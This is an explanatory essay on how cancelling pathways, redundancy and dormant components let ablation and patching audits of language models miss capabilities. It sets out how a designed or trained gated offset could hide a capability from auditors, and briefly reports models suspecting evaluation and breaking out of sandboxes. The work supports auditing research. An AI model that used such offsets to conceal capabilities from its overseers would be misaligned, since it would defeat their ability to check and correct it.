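# Offsetting pathways and capabilities hidden from ablation-based audits

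## What does an ablation audit test, and what would hiding from it mean?

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network does. A researcher replaces the part's output with something uninformative, runs the network again and measures how its behaviour changes. Auditors can use ablation to look for abilities or aims that an AI model's ordinary behaviour does not show. If removing a part doesn't change the model's behaviour, an auditor would naturally conclude that the part does nothing.

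That conclusion can be wrong. A part may affect the output through two routes that push in opposite directions and cancel on the inputs the auditor tried. On other inputs, one of the routes may be inactive, and the part then has a large effect. Whether such cancellation could hide a capability from an audit depends on how a language model combines its parts' outputs and on what the auditor measures.

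### The running sum

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all *components*, meaning parts whose output a researcher can change individually.

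A component computes an output and adds it to the vector it reads, rather than overwriting that vector. The vector is therefore a running total of everything earlier components have written, and every later component reads from it. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*.

After the last layer the model converts the total into one score for each possible next token, the token's *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. A sentence that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use as an example shows how a researcher scores this: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right continuation is "Mary". The *logit difference*, Mary's logit minus John's, measures how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is a sum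 too, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

logit difference = (contribution of the input) + (contribution of component 1) + (contribution of component 2) + …

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference over the alternatives partly because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. The component's effect on a probability, however, depends on everything else that contributes to the logits. In their example, adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

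### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, the researcher replaces its output with something else. *Zero ablation* uses zeros. This is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning in the network, and the later layers may receive a total unlike any that occurred in training. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on a different input. Both keep the network closer to its usual state. But Miller and colleagues point out that they also remove less, because they delete what varies across the chosen inputs and leave whatever is constant.

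In an invented example, head A favours "Mary", and a later component B reads A's output and also favours "Mary". A researcher sets A's output to zero and lets the rest of the network recompute.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Before | After zero-ablating A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | +1.2 | 0 |
| Later component B | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Everything else | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.1 |

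Before the ablation the model rates "Mary" about twenty times as likely as "John"; afterwards, about three times. (A researcher who recorded only whether the top answer was right would have seen no change at all.)

The drop of 1.9 is A's *total effect*, the full change in the output when the researcher alters A. Of this, 1.2 is A's *direct effect*, the loss of A's own contribution, which reaches the output without passing through any later component. The other 0.7 is A's *indirect effect*, which occurs because B contributes less when its input no longer includes what A wrote. The two effects can have opposite signs. If B had responded to A by pushing towards "John" with a strength of 1.2, the total effect would have been zero, even though A affected the output through both routes.

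An ordinary ablation measures only a component's total effect. *Path patching* can separate the direct and indirect parts by sending the component's altered output to one chosen destination while every other component receives the original. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish: A may act on the output only through B, or A may act directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal.

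*Activation patching* is the more targeted relative of ablation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and copies a component's output from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda's example pairs "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". If copying a component's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the model from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark it is. A component that registers only that the answer should be a place behaves the same way in both runs, so patching between these two prompts will not find it. (Usage varies: Miller and colleagues treat activation patching and resample ablation as the same thing. Here "activation patching" means that the researcher picked the second input for its contrast with the first.)

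Copying values from an altered input into a normal run tests whether a component is *necessary* for the behaviour, while copying values from the normal run into a run on the altered input tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show that the two tests can give different results. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". Corrupting the head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. In a run on random words, restoring only the head doesn't bring the completion back, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron does. The head affects the output only through the neuron.

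### From "no change" to "no mechanism"

An auditor who suspects that a component carries some mechanism would reason roughly as follows.

1. Choose a set of inputs, a score, a replacement value, and a threshold below which a change in the score counts as no change.
2. Replace the component's output on those inputs and measure the change.
3. If the change falls below the threshold, record a *null result*.
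4. Conclude that the component was not contributing to the behaviour.
5. Conclude that the suspected mechanism is absent, or at least inactive.

The first three steps are measurements, and the last two rest on the premise that deleting something important to a task should damage performance on that task. Miller and colleagues give this premise as the intuition behind ablation. If it always held, an ablation that did no damage would show that nothing important had been removed. An offset is a counterexample, and so is *redundancy*, where two components can each do the job alone. Self-repair, in which later components change after an ablation and make up for part of the loss, also weakens the premise.

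Even if we grant the premise, a null result may be used to support claims of very different strength, and an audit report can switch from one claim to another without anyone noticing.

The weakest claim is that the model does not use the component *on these inputs*. Even this goes beyond the measurement, which shows only that the component's total effect on one score, relative to one replacement value, was small. To conclude that the component is unused, the auditor has to rule out both that its direct and indirect effects cancelled and that a backup took over.

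To make the stronger claim that the model does not use the component on *any* input, the auditor also needs reason to think that the tested inputs resemble the untested ones in the relevant way. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results support claims only about the prompts that produced them.

The strongest claim, that the *model lacks the capability*, is about the whole network rather than a component. The capability might sit in a component that the auditor never ablated, or it might be spread over many components so that no single one matters much. Attention heads and neurons are convenient units to ablate, but they may not match how the network's computation is organized. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, notes that single neurons and attention heads often respond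 to several unrelated things.

Suppose a model can translate Welsh, and an auditor ablates its heads one at a time while it answers questions in English. The heads that matter only for Welsh will give null results. The weakest claim is then true of them, but the two stronger ones are false. These heads are a *dormant mechanism*, one that produces no output on the inputs tested but does on others, and no offset is involved. An auditor who recorded each head's activity would see that these heads were barely active. An offset is a harder case because the component is clearly active on the test inputs and writes to the residual stream, yet still gives a null result, so even the weakest claim is false.

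### Concealment

Here, a capability is *concealed* from an audit if the model can use it on some inputs but the audit's tests find no mechanism for it. The model need not intend to hide it. Whether a capability is concealed also depends on the audit. Ablating single heads on a thousand English prompts may miss a capability that is obvious to someone who ablates heads in pairs, and anyone who finds the right input will see it in the model's behaviour without examining the model's internals.

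An offset can be accidental, trained or designed. It is accidental if ordinary training produced two routes that cancel on the audit's inputs, but did not favour that result. It is trained if the training process favoured models that gave clean results when their internals were inspected in some way, and an offset was one way to get those results. It is designed if a person arranged it on purpose.

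An accidental offset, a designed one, and one that arises from training against the test could all produce exactly the same table of ablation results, but the accidental one should surprise the auditor most. For an offset to conceal anything, some part of the network has to act as a *gate* that controls which inputs the cancellation holds on and which it doesn't. In the accidental case, the gate must match the auditor's choice of inputs by luck. A designer who knows the test inputs can make it match, and training against the test at least creates some pressure toward a match.

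### What published audits use

If ablation could give misleading results, it probably wouldn't matter very much yet for the audits that developers and outside researchers published in 2025 and 2026, because few of their conclusions seem to rest on finding that an ablation had no effect.

These exercises usually share the aim that Marks and colleagues set in 2025. As *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes it, they trained a model with a hidden misaligned objective and judged auditing techniques by how much each helped to diagnose it. Later work repeatedly uses *steering*, a white-box tool (one that acts on the model's internals) that adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model writes. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, gives its auditing agent steering vectors. One type comes from the difference between a model's activations on honest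 and on deceptive responses, and the researchers set its strength by how well it drew out confessions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives its auditing agent a similar honesty vector as one of three white-box tools, in audits of 163 models with planted biases. Both use steering to get the model to say something revealing. *Spilling the Beans* cites findings that steering generalises poorly and can damage capabilities, but these problems are different from those of a null ablation.

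One developer audit comes closer to ablation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, then reran its behavioural tests. The result, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was a modest increase in some misaligned behaviour, chiefly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other evaluations. Because of the increase, Anthropic warned that the model might assist misuse somewhat more readily in real deployment than in tests. It also allowed that suspecting a test may simply be part of how the model recognises misuse. The "limited effects" are the closest here to a null result. A reader who took them as proof that evaluation awareness plays no part in those other behaviours would be making the weakest of the three claims above without checking its premise.

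The same audit also examined internal states without removing anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into text. They used it to find cases where the model represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

Developers mostly judge whether a model has a dangerous capability by looking at what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses biological, cyber and research abilities through task evaluations. Its executive summary does not mention ablation, and its section on white-box analysis, which is part of the discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is, takes up about four of more than two hundred pages. For the successor model, Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's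 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, transcript reviews and external testing. It also reports that the new models more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

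Behavioural tests lose value when a model can recognise them, which is a reason to expect audits to rely more on internal evidence in future. Research on circuits, the groups of components that researchers hold responsible for particular behaviours, already relies heavily on ablation. Miller and colleagues compare seven such studies, all of which replace activations to support their claims, though no two use exactly the same method. A developer who cited work of this kind as evidence that a model lacks some mechanism would also be relying on its assumptions.

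## How can removing a component that matters change nothing?

Four invented networks show the main ways an ablation can have no measured effect. Each has two components of interest and starts with a score of 5, which might be a logit difference for some behaviour the auditor cares about. "Removing" a component means zero-ablating it.

In the first network, the rest of the model contributes 5 to the score. Component C adds 3 directly, and a later component M reads C's output and subtracts the same amount, so the score is 5. If the auditor removes C, M stops subtracting and the score stays at 5. If the auditor removes only M, the score rises to 8. If the auditor removes both, it is 5 again. A fourth measurement takes more work. The auditor removes C but forces M to keep its original output, so M still subtracts 3 and the score falls to 2.

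The second network also has two components with opposite effects, but neither takes the other's output as input. P adds 3 and Q subtracts 3, whatever happens to the other.

The third case is redundancy. The rest of the model contributes 2, and either A or B can supply the missing 3. Having both adds nothing, because one is enough to bring whatever reads them to its maximum.

In the fourth, D and the component E that reads its output form a dormant mechanism. They are inactive on the tested inputs but might add 3 on others.

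| Network | Intact | First component removed | Second removed | Both removed | First removed, second held at its old output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One source, two routes (C, M) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Independent and opposed (P, Q) | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Redundancy (A, B) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Dormant mechanism (D, E) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An auditor who removed only C, A or D would record the same null result for three very different components.

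The measured result for C is correct. C has a direct effect of +3 on the score and an indirect effect, through M, of −3, so its total effect is zero. Whether C "causes" the score depends on which of these effects we mean. Hitchcock (2003) argues in *Of Humean Bondage* that this is the normal situation. He thinks philosophers have wasted effort looking for *the* causal relation, when there are several, each important in some contexts and not in others. He notes that the index of Judea Pearl's standard book on causal modelling lists total effect, direct effect, indirect effect and more, but no definition by Pearl of causation itself. It is therefore more precise for an auditor to write that C has no total effect than that it has no effect.

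C's effect also depends on M. Removing C changes nothing while M is working, but lowers the score from 8 to 5 once M is gone. This dependence is an *interaction effect*. The second network has no interaction effect, because P adds 3 to the score whether or not Q is there.

### What a sweep of every component finds

A null result on C would mislead an auditor who suspected C in advance and tested only C. But an auditor who ablates every component in turn will find that removing M changes the score by 3. Removing M also reveals C's capability on ordinary inputs, so the auditor doesn't have to find the rare input on which the model would use it.

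An auditor can miss this in at least three ways. The first is to look only for drops in the score. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a paper on the causal assumptions behind interpretability research, describes circuits as the parts of a network that *increase* a target score. M decreases the score, so an auditor who ranked components by how far the score fell on removal would rank M last.

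The second is to remove components in large groups. Suppose C is an attention head and M is the MLP in the same layer. An auditor who ablated whole layers would remove both at once and get 5, although ablating the MLP alone would give 8. With redundancy, by contrast, ablation has a visible effect only if the group contains both A and B. So neither small nor large groups are safer in general.

The third is to set a reporting threshold above the size of the individual effects. Suppose thirty components share M's work, each reading C and subtracting 0.1, and the auditor reports only changes of 0.25 or more. Removing C changes nothing, and removing any one of the thirty raises the score by only 0.1. The auditor therefore reports nothing from the sweep, even though removing all thirty would raise the score to 8.

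Mueller objects to such thresholds more generally because they sort continuous measurements into causes and non-causes at a somewhat arbitrary point. In the example, removing any three of the thirty components together would cross the threshold, but if the model had 1,000 components, an auditor choosing three at random would pick only from those thirty about once in 41,000 tries. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch all thirty individually, along with every other component that has an effect of that size.

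### Why concealment needs a gate

So far C's contribution cancels on the tested inputs, and nothing has been said about other inputs. One formula covers both:

y = b + a(x)[w − v·g(x)]

Here y is the score on input x, and b is the contribution of the rest of the network, which we can treat as constant. C has activity a(x) on the input. Its direct route to the score has strength w, and the opposing route through M has strength v. The *gate*, g(x), runs from 0, where M does not oppose C, to 1, where M opposes it at full strength.

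With the first network's numbers (b = 5, a = 1, w = v = 3), the score is 5 when the gate g is 1, 6.5 when g is 0.5, and 8 when g is 0.

Removing C sets a(x) to zero and leaves y = b, so the ablation changes the score by the size of a(x)[w − v·g(x)]. This product is zero if a(x) is zero, which is a dormant mechanism, or if the bracket is zero, which is an offset. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026), a paper on inferring causal structure, makes the same distinction for linear systems in general, where two causally connected variables can look unrelated because a coefficient is zero or because the terms from several paths cancel.

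Suppose the bracket is zero on every possible input. C and M are both active and both write to the residual stream, but together they never change the score, so the model scores the same as one without either of them. The offset therefore hides no capability that anyone could use, at least until further training or an edit stops C and M from cancelling. An offset can hide a capability only if g(x) varies, which requires something in the network to compute g(x).

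The auditor can therefore look for the gate as well as C and M. The gate has to detect what distinguishes inputs where the offset holds from inputs where it lifts, and it has to influence M. If it keeps M on for ordinary inputs, removing it has the same effect as removing M, and the score rises to 8. If it is instead inactive on ordinary inputs and acts only to switch M off, it is itself a dormant mechanism, and removing it changes nothing on those inputs. Removing M would still raise the score to 8.

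The gate might be part of M itself. M's neurons might respond to C on some inputs but not others, because something else in the residual stream pushes them below their activation threshold. In that case, the auditor would find the gate by examining M's inputs rather than by searching for another component.

A gated offset seems a more roundabout way to hide a capability from an ablation audit than gating C directly. If the gate acted on C and made a(x) zero on the tested inputs, every removal would be null, as in the fourth row of the table. With the offset, the auditor can still detect M by removing it. But C, unlike a dormant component, is active when the auditor removes it, so it appears to have passed a test.

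### Causal faithfulness

Statisticians and philosophers knew about cancelling causes long before anyone ablated a language model. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes the best-known example, which Hesslow published in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also make pregnancy less likely, and pregnancy is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who don't.

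With X for the pill, Z for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis, the paper writes this as

Z = αX

Y = βZ − γX

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (αβ − γ)X, so the pill's total effect is zero when γ = αβ. (In this example α is negative, because the pill prevents pregnancy. γ is then negative too, and the direct term −γX raises the risk.)

The pill corresponds to C and pregnancy to M. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, works through the same kind of cancellation with random noise added to both equations. The cause, X, drops out of the equation for the outcome, but the noise from the middle variable remains. In Hesslow's example, pregnancies that have nothing to do with the pill still cause thrombosis. Likewise, M can pass on information from its other inputs while it cancels C.

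People who try to infer causes from data usually rule out such cases by assumption. The assumption comes from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, and builds on a more basic one, the *Causal Markov Condition*. This condition applies to a graph with an arrow from each variable to everything it affects directly. It holds if each variable, once we know its direct causes, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. For a particular graph, the condition implies that certain variables will be independent of each other.

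The *Faithfulness Condition* says that there are no other independences: every one that holds in the data follows from the Markov condition applied to the graph. Hesslow's graph has arrows from the pill to pregnancy, from the pill to thrombosis, and from pregnancy to thrombosis. The Markov condition predicts no independences for this graph. If the pill and thrombosis are nevertheless independent, the data violate faithfulness. (*Circuit faithfulness*, which measures how well a selected part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole, is a different idea with an unfortunately similar name.)

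For linear systems, *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) gives a version of faithfulness that is closer to an ablation. It requires that no variable have a total causal effect of zero on anything downstream of it. The total effect is the product of the coefficients along each path, summed over all paths. For C, the direct path gives +3 and the path through M gives −3, which cancel. An auditor who concludes that C has no route to the output because removing it changed nothing is assuming faithfulness in this sense, probably without saying so.

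Faithfulness is an odd thing for an auditor to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) calls it a methodological principle rather than a metaphysical one. When two variables are independent, one should prefer a causal structure that implies the independence over one that merely allows it. This preference may be sensible for choosing between explanations of survey data, but it isn't evidence that a particular component does nothing.

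Spirtes and colleagues defend the faithfulness condition partly by arguing that exact cancellation requires very special coefficients, which is reassuring only if nothing selects for those coefficients. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, identifies control systems as a class of exceptions. Their function is to hold a variable constant against disturbances, so they routinely violate faithfulness, and still do when their parameters change.

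### What intervening does and doesn't fix

Much of this literature is about passive observation, but an auditor can also intervene, which helps with one kind of cancellation. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) gives an example in which a variable A raises an outcome with a coefficient of 2, while a second variable, U, moves with A and lowers the outcome by the same amount. When the analyst adjusts for the only usable covariate, A and the outcome look unrelated. An experimenter who sets A directly breaks its connection with U and can then see the effect of 2.

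The same experiment fails on C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an intervention overrides a variable's normal causes, which amounts to deleting the arrows that point *into* it. The arrows leading out remain. C's offset runs through one of these, from C to M, so changing C also changes M. Ablation therefore handles cancellation that comes from a shared cause, but not cancellation between two opposing routes from the component itself.

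Even so, the auditor is much better placed than Hesslow's statistician. The pill and thrombosis are unrelated overall but related among women with the same pregnancy status. This pattern also fits a different graph, in which the pill and thrombosis both cause pregnancy. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* describes this failure of faithfulness as undetectable for that reason, although some cancellations along longer paths can be detected. We use medical knowledge to reject the alternative graph. In a neural network, the order of the layers rules it out, since M's output can't affect C's on the same pass if M comes later.

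Knowing the time order of the variables can remove the need to assume faithfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Pearl that probabilities alone settle the causal graph if the time order is known, there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and the Markov and minimality conditions hold. Minimality is weaker than faithfulness and requires every arrow to make some difference once the other direct causes are fixed.

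In a network, the auditor knows the order and can, in principle, observe every variable, but the last requirement fails. Because M's output is a fixed function of what it receives, "C active, M silent" may never occur, however many inputs the auditor tests. The auditor can create that combination by intervening on M. The last column of the table shows the converse, "C silent, M still subtracting". Both show C's direct effect at its full size of 3.

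### Near misses and averages

An offset doesn't have to be exact to produce a null result, because nobody can tell a very small correlation from zero with a finite sample. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* describes a stricter assumption that statisticians use for this reason, called λ-strong faithfulness. It requires the correlation between any two causally connected variables to exceed some positive number λ in absolute value, whereas ordinary faithfulness requires only that it not be zero.

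An auditor's threshold has a similar role. With w = 3, the gate at 1 and a threshold of 0.25, any v between 2.75 and 3.25 gives a null result. An auditor also can't infer the size of the two routes from the size of the net effect. A change of 0.1 could be the difference between 3.0 and 2.9, or between 30.0 and 29.9, or the whole effect of a component with only one weak route.

*TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer causes from time series, accordingly treats cancellation as a matter of degree. It builds systems in which one variable affects another both directly and through a third, then gradually adjusts the coefficients to bring the first two closer to independence. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) discusses the assumption an analyst would need in such cases, which is that a weak association is not what remains when strong dependencies cancel.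 It adds that the degree of cancellation is less clearly measurable in non-linear systems. Language models are non-linear, so in a real one w and v would be local approximations that change from one input to the next.

Effects can also cancel between inputs, with no second route involved. Spirtes and colleagues reproduce an example from the statistician M. G. Kendall, with invented figures for patients who did or did not receive a treatment:

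| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 80 of 120 (67%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Women | 20 of 30 (67%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |
| All | 100 of 150 (67%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

Treatment is associated with more recoveries among men and fewer among women, and the two differences cancel in the total. Similarly, if removing a component raised the score by 3 on half the prompts and lowered it by 3 on the other half, the average change would be zero. An auditor could detect this much more easily than offsetting pathways, because it would be visible in the changes on individual prompts.

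### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Ablation parallels the counterfactual theory of causation associated with the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, event B causally depends on event A if B would have happened with A and would not have happened without A. Ablating a component tests the second condition. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory along with two of its known problems, and that both make them overlook components in predictable ways.

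His first problem is that dependence is not always transitive. He borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, since the boulder would otherwise have killed the hiker. The ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. The first row of the table has the same structure, with the boulder as C and the ducking as M.

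Mueller expects chains of this kind to be common in neural networks. One set of conditions that guarantees dependence will carry through a chain requires the intermediate step to lie on *every* path from the first component to the last. A single neuron or head rarely does, because many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer does, but it's hard to interpret as one unit. Mueller also comes close to describing an offset when he says that a neuron may strongly influence a second neuron that strongly influences the output, yet have very little effect on the output itself, because it also triggers a mechanism that cancels the second neuron's effect.

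One response is to measure effects on something other than the final output. Mueller tried this on Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had mapped how the model continues the numbered list "1", "2", "3" with "4". Their map included a feature that promotes the next item in a series. A feature here is a pattern of activity, found by a separately trained network, that is easier to interpret than a single neuron. Nothing on the map fed into this feature.

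Mueller repeated the search but measured changes in the feature's activation instead of the logit difference. He found a chain of features leading up to that feature: first those that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

In the first network of the table, this approach would expose C, because removing C changes M's output from −3 to 0 regardless of the effect on the score. The drawback is that it brings in many components. Mueller's search also returned features that respond to numbers inside citations, and he was unsure whether they belonged in the explanation. He treats the case as an anecdote, and it involves one feature in a very small model.

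His second problem is redundancy. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it together, the bottle would have broken with either rock alone, so neither counts as a cause when the rocks are tested one at a time. Mueller suggests this might arise in a network where one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, either detector might be enough by itself to drive the third component almost to its maximum, so removing just one would barely matter. More varied questions would distinguish the two detectors' effects.

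In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads, attention heads that take over when a researcher ablates another head, as preemption. He says single ablations would find the main component but not the backup. This can be true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, single ablations find neither component. For example, if the rest of the model contributes 2 to the score, the main component adds 3, and the backup adds 3 only when the main component is inactive, then removing either one leaves the score at 5 and removing both lowers it to 2.

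A full backup of this kind is also an offset. The main component adds 3 directly and takes away 3 indirectly by suppressing its backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a biological version to argue that faithfulness can't be a conceptual truth about causes: a gene codes for a protein and suppresses another gene that codes for the same protein, so the protein is there whether or not the first gene operates. This arrangement is worse for a single-component sweep than the first network, because it has no component like M whose removal changes the score. But the auditor can still see the behaviour on the tested inputs and has failed only to locate it, whereas with a gated offset the behaviour is also missing from those inputs.

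The two also need different remedies. Mueller recommends that researchers both ablate active components and inject activity into inactive ones, and count a component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. This works for redundancy. On an input where A and B are both silent, switching on A raises the score from 2 to 5. It doesn't work for the first network, because if the auditor switches on C where it was silent, M reads the injected signal and subtracts it, so the score stays at 5 as long as the gate holds.

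Removing components in combination would find redundant causes, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible and suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time.

He also notes that preemption had been found in language models by 2024, but simultaneous redundancy of the rock-throwing kind had not. When several components push in the same direction, their effects often add up, and each then makes a measurable contribution. This is somewhat reassuring, but whether a contribution counts as measurable still depends on the threshold, as with the thirty small components.

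Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random, which weakens the case for accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable. Networks may encode some kinds of behaviour redundantly more often than others, and a method that misses redundant causes would then keep missing the same kinds. This seems more serious for an auditor than for most researchers, because someone explaining a known behaviour can see that part of it remains unexplained, while an auditor looking for an unknown capability has no known behaviour to check against.

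## How do the audit's inputs and settings decide whether an offset shows?

The results in the four-network table depend on the auditor replacing outputs with zeros and on the gate holding on every tested input. If the auditor uses another replacement value, the first network can produce the same results as a dormant mechanism. On an input where the gate lifts, removing C alone exposes it.

### Replacement values

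Suppose C adds 3 to the score and M subtracts 3 on every ordinary prompt, and the auditor uses mean ablation with averages taken over those prompts. M's average output is −3, so ablating M replaces −3 with −3 and the score stays at 5. Ablating C, or both together, also leaves the score at 5, as does resample ablation with another ordinary prompt, because each replacement equals the original output. Zero-ablating M would have raised the score to 8.

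Real outputs vary, so the dose would rarely be exactly zero. If C's activity ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, M's output would range from −2.4 to −3.6, and mean-ablating M would move the score by up to 0.6 either way. The auditor would then measure how much M's contribution varies, which can be far smaller than the contribution itself.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in a network whose workings are fully known because a program called Tracr compiled it from a short algorithm instead of training it. The network computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head carries only token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so resampling the connection changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys information the network needs. Earlier researchers counted this connection as part of the correct circuit when they tested three search methods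 that relied on resampling, and the methods appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key based on resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

In activation patching, the replacement depends on the contrasting prompt. If the auditor copies M's output from another ordinary prompt, nothing changes. If the offset is absent on the contrasting prompt, M's output there is 0, and copying it into an ordinary run raises the score to 8. Copying C's output from the same prompt has no effect, because C is equally active on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several sets of contrasting prompts where necessary, which seems especially sensible here because the auditor doesn't know in advance which contrast will change M's output.

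### Silent and cancelled components

If the components' outputs were constant and the auditor used mean ablation, every entry in the first network's row of the table would be 5, as for the dormant mechanism. The auditor can still tell the two cases apart by recording the components' outputs.

| | Dormant mechanism (D, E) | Offset (C, M) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output on ordinary inputs | Almost none | Large |
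| Zero-ablating each component on ordinary inputs | No change | No change for C, +3 for M |
| Mean-ablating each component on ordinary inputs | No change | Little or no change |
| Removing the first component on an input where the mechanism acts | −3 | −3 |

Ordinary models contain *dormant* components. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code from GitHub. When dormant, the head is an "attention sink", directing most of its attention to a token that contributes very little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing a head that is dormant on Wikipedia text doesn't change the model's prediction error on that text. An auditor who tested only encyclopaedia articles would therefore find no effect, but adding a few samples of code would correct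 the result.

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of a head's activity. They show which tokens the head reads from, but it may still write very little if those tokens' value vectors are small. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* therefore also scores heads by their value vectors and final outputs.

An active component with no measured effect is fairly weak evidence of an offset. The component might write something that matters only for tokens outside the auditor's score, or it might have a backup. It might also write the same thing on every prompt, in which case mean ablation would leave its output in place. Such components are candidates for further examination, and a narrower score will generally produce more of them.

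### Scores, averages and thresholds

The logit difference between two names would not change if a component raised both logits equally, or if it affected only the logits of chemical names. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that this score depends on which alternative the researcher compares with the right answer, and that this choice may not be meaningful when several continuations are plausible. Measuring changes across the whole output distribution avoids the choice, but a change confined to very improbable tokens may barely affect that measure.

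Averaging can also cancel opposite effects on different prompts, as with Kendall's patients. If the changes are +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half:

size of the average effect = |(+2 − 2)/2| = 0

average size of the effect = (|+2| + |−2|)/2 = 2

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution by averaging its signed effects, but they estimate it by taking absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative effects are less likely to cancel. Their estimate uses gradients as a fast approximation to activation patching. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in approximating one of them can make the estimated total far too small. In their experiments, this failure tended to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduced the problem.

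Mean ablation works particularly badly with signed averages. When the auditor replaces M's varying output with its average, the score rises on some prompts and falls on others, and these changes sum to exactly zero. The auditor will record a null for any component that contributes additively to the score, however large its contributions, provided that the average comes from the same prompts and the score compares the same tokens on each.

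Averaging absolute effects fixes this, but random variation no longer cancels. If an irrelevant component's effects were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their absolute values would average about 0.8. An auditor who switches to absolute effects therefore needs a new threshold.

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to state what a threshold has ruled out. Their null hypothesis is that a component has an effect of *at least* some size θ, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. In a standard significance test, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and failing to reject it proves little. By patching random subsets of components, they put upper bounds, at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence, on the effects of all components outside the 1,024 their method ranked highest. But the bounds apply to total effects on the chosen prompts, so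 C would satisfy them, because its total effect on those prompts really is zero.

### How many random prompts are enough?

Suppose the offset lifts on one input in 10,000, and the auditor draws n prompts independently from the distribution to which that rate applies. The probability that at least one of them lifts the offset is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Random prompts | Chance of including a lifting input |
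| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

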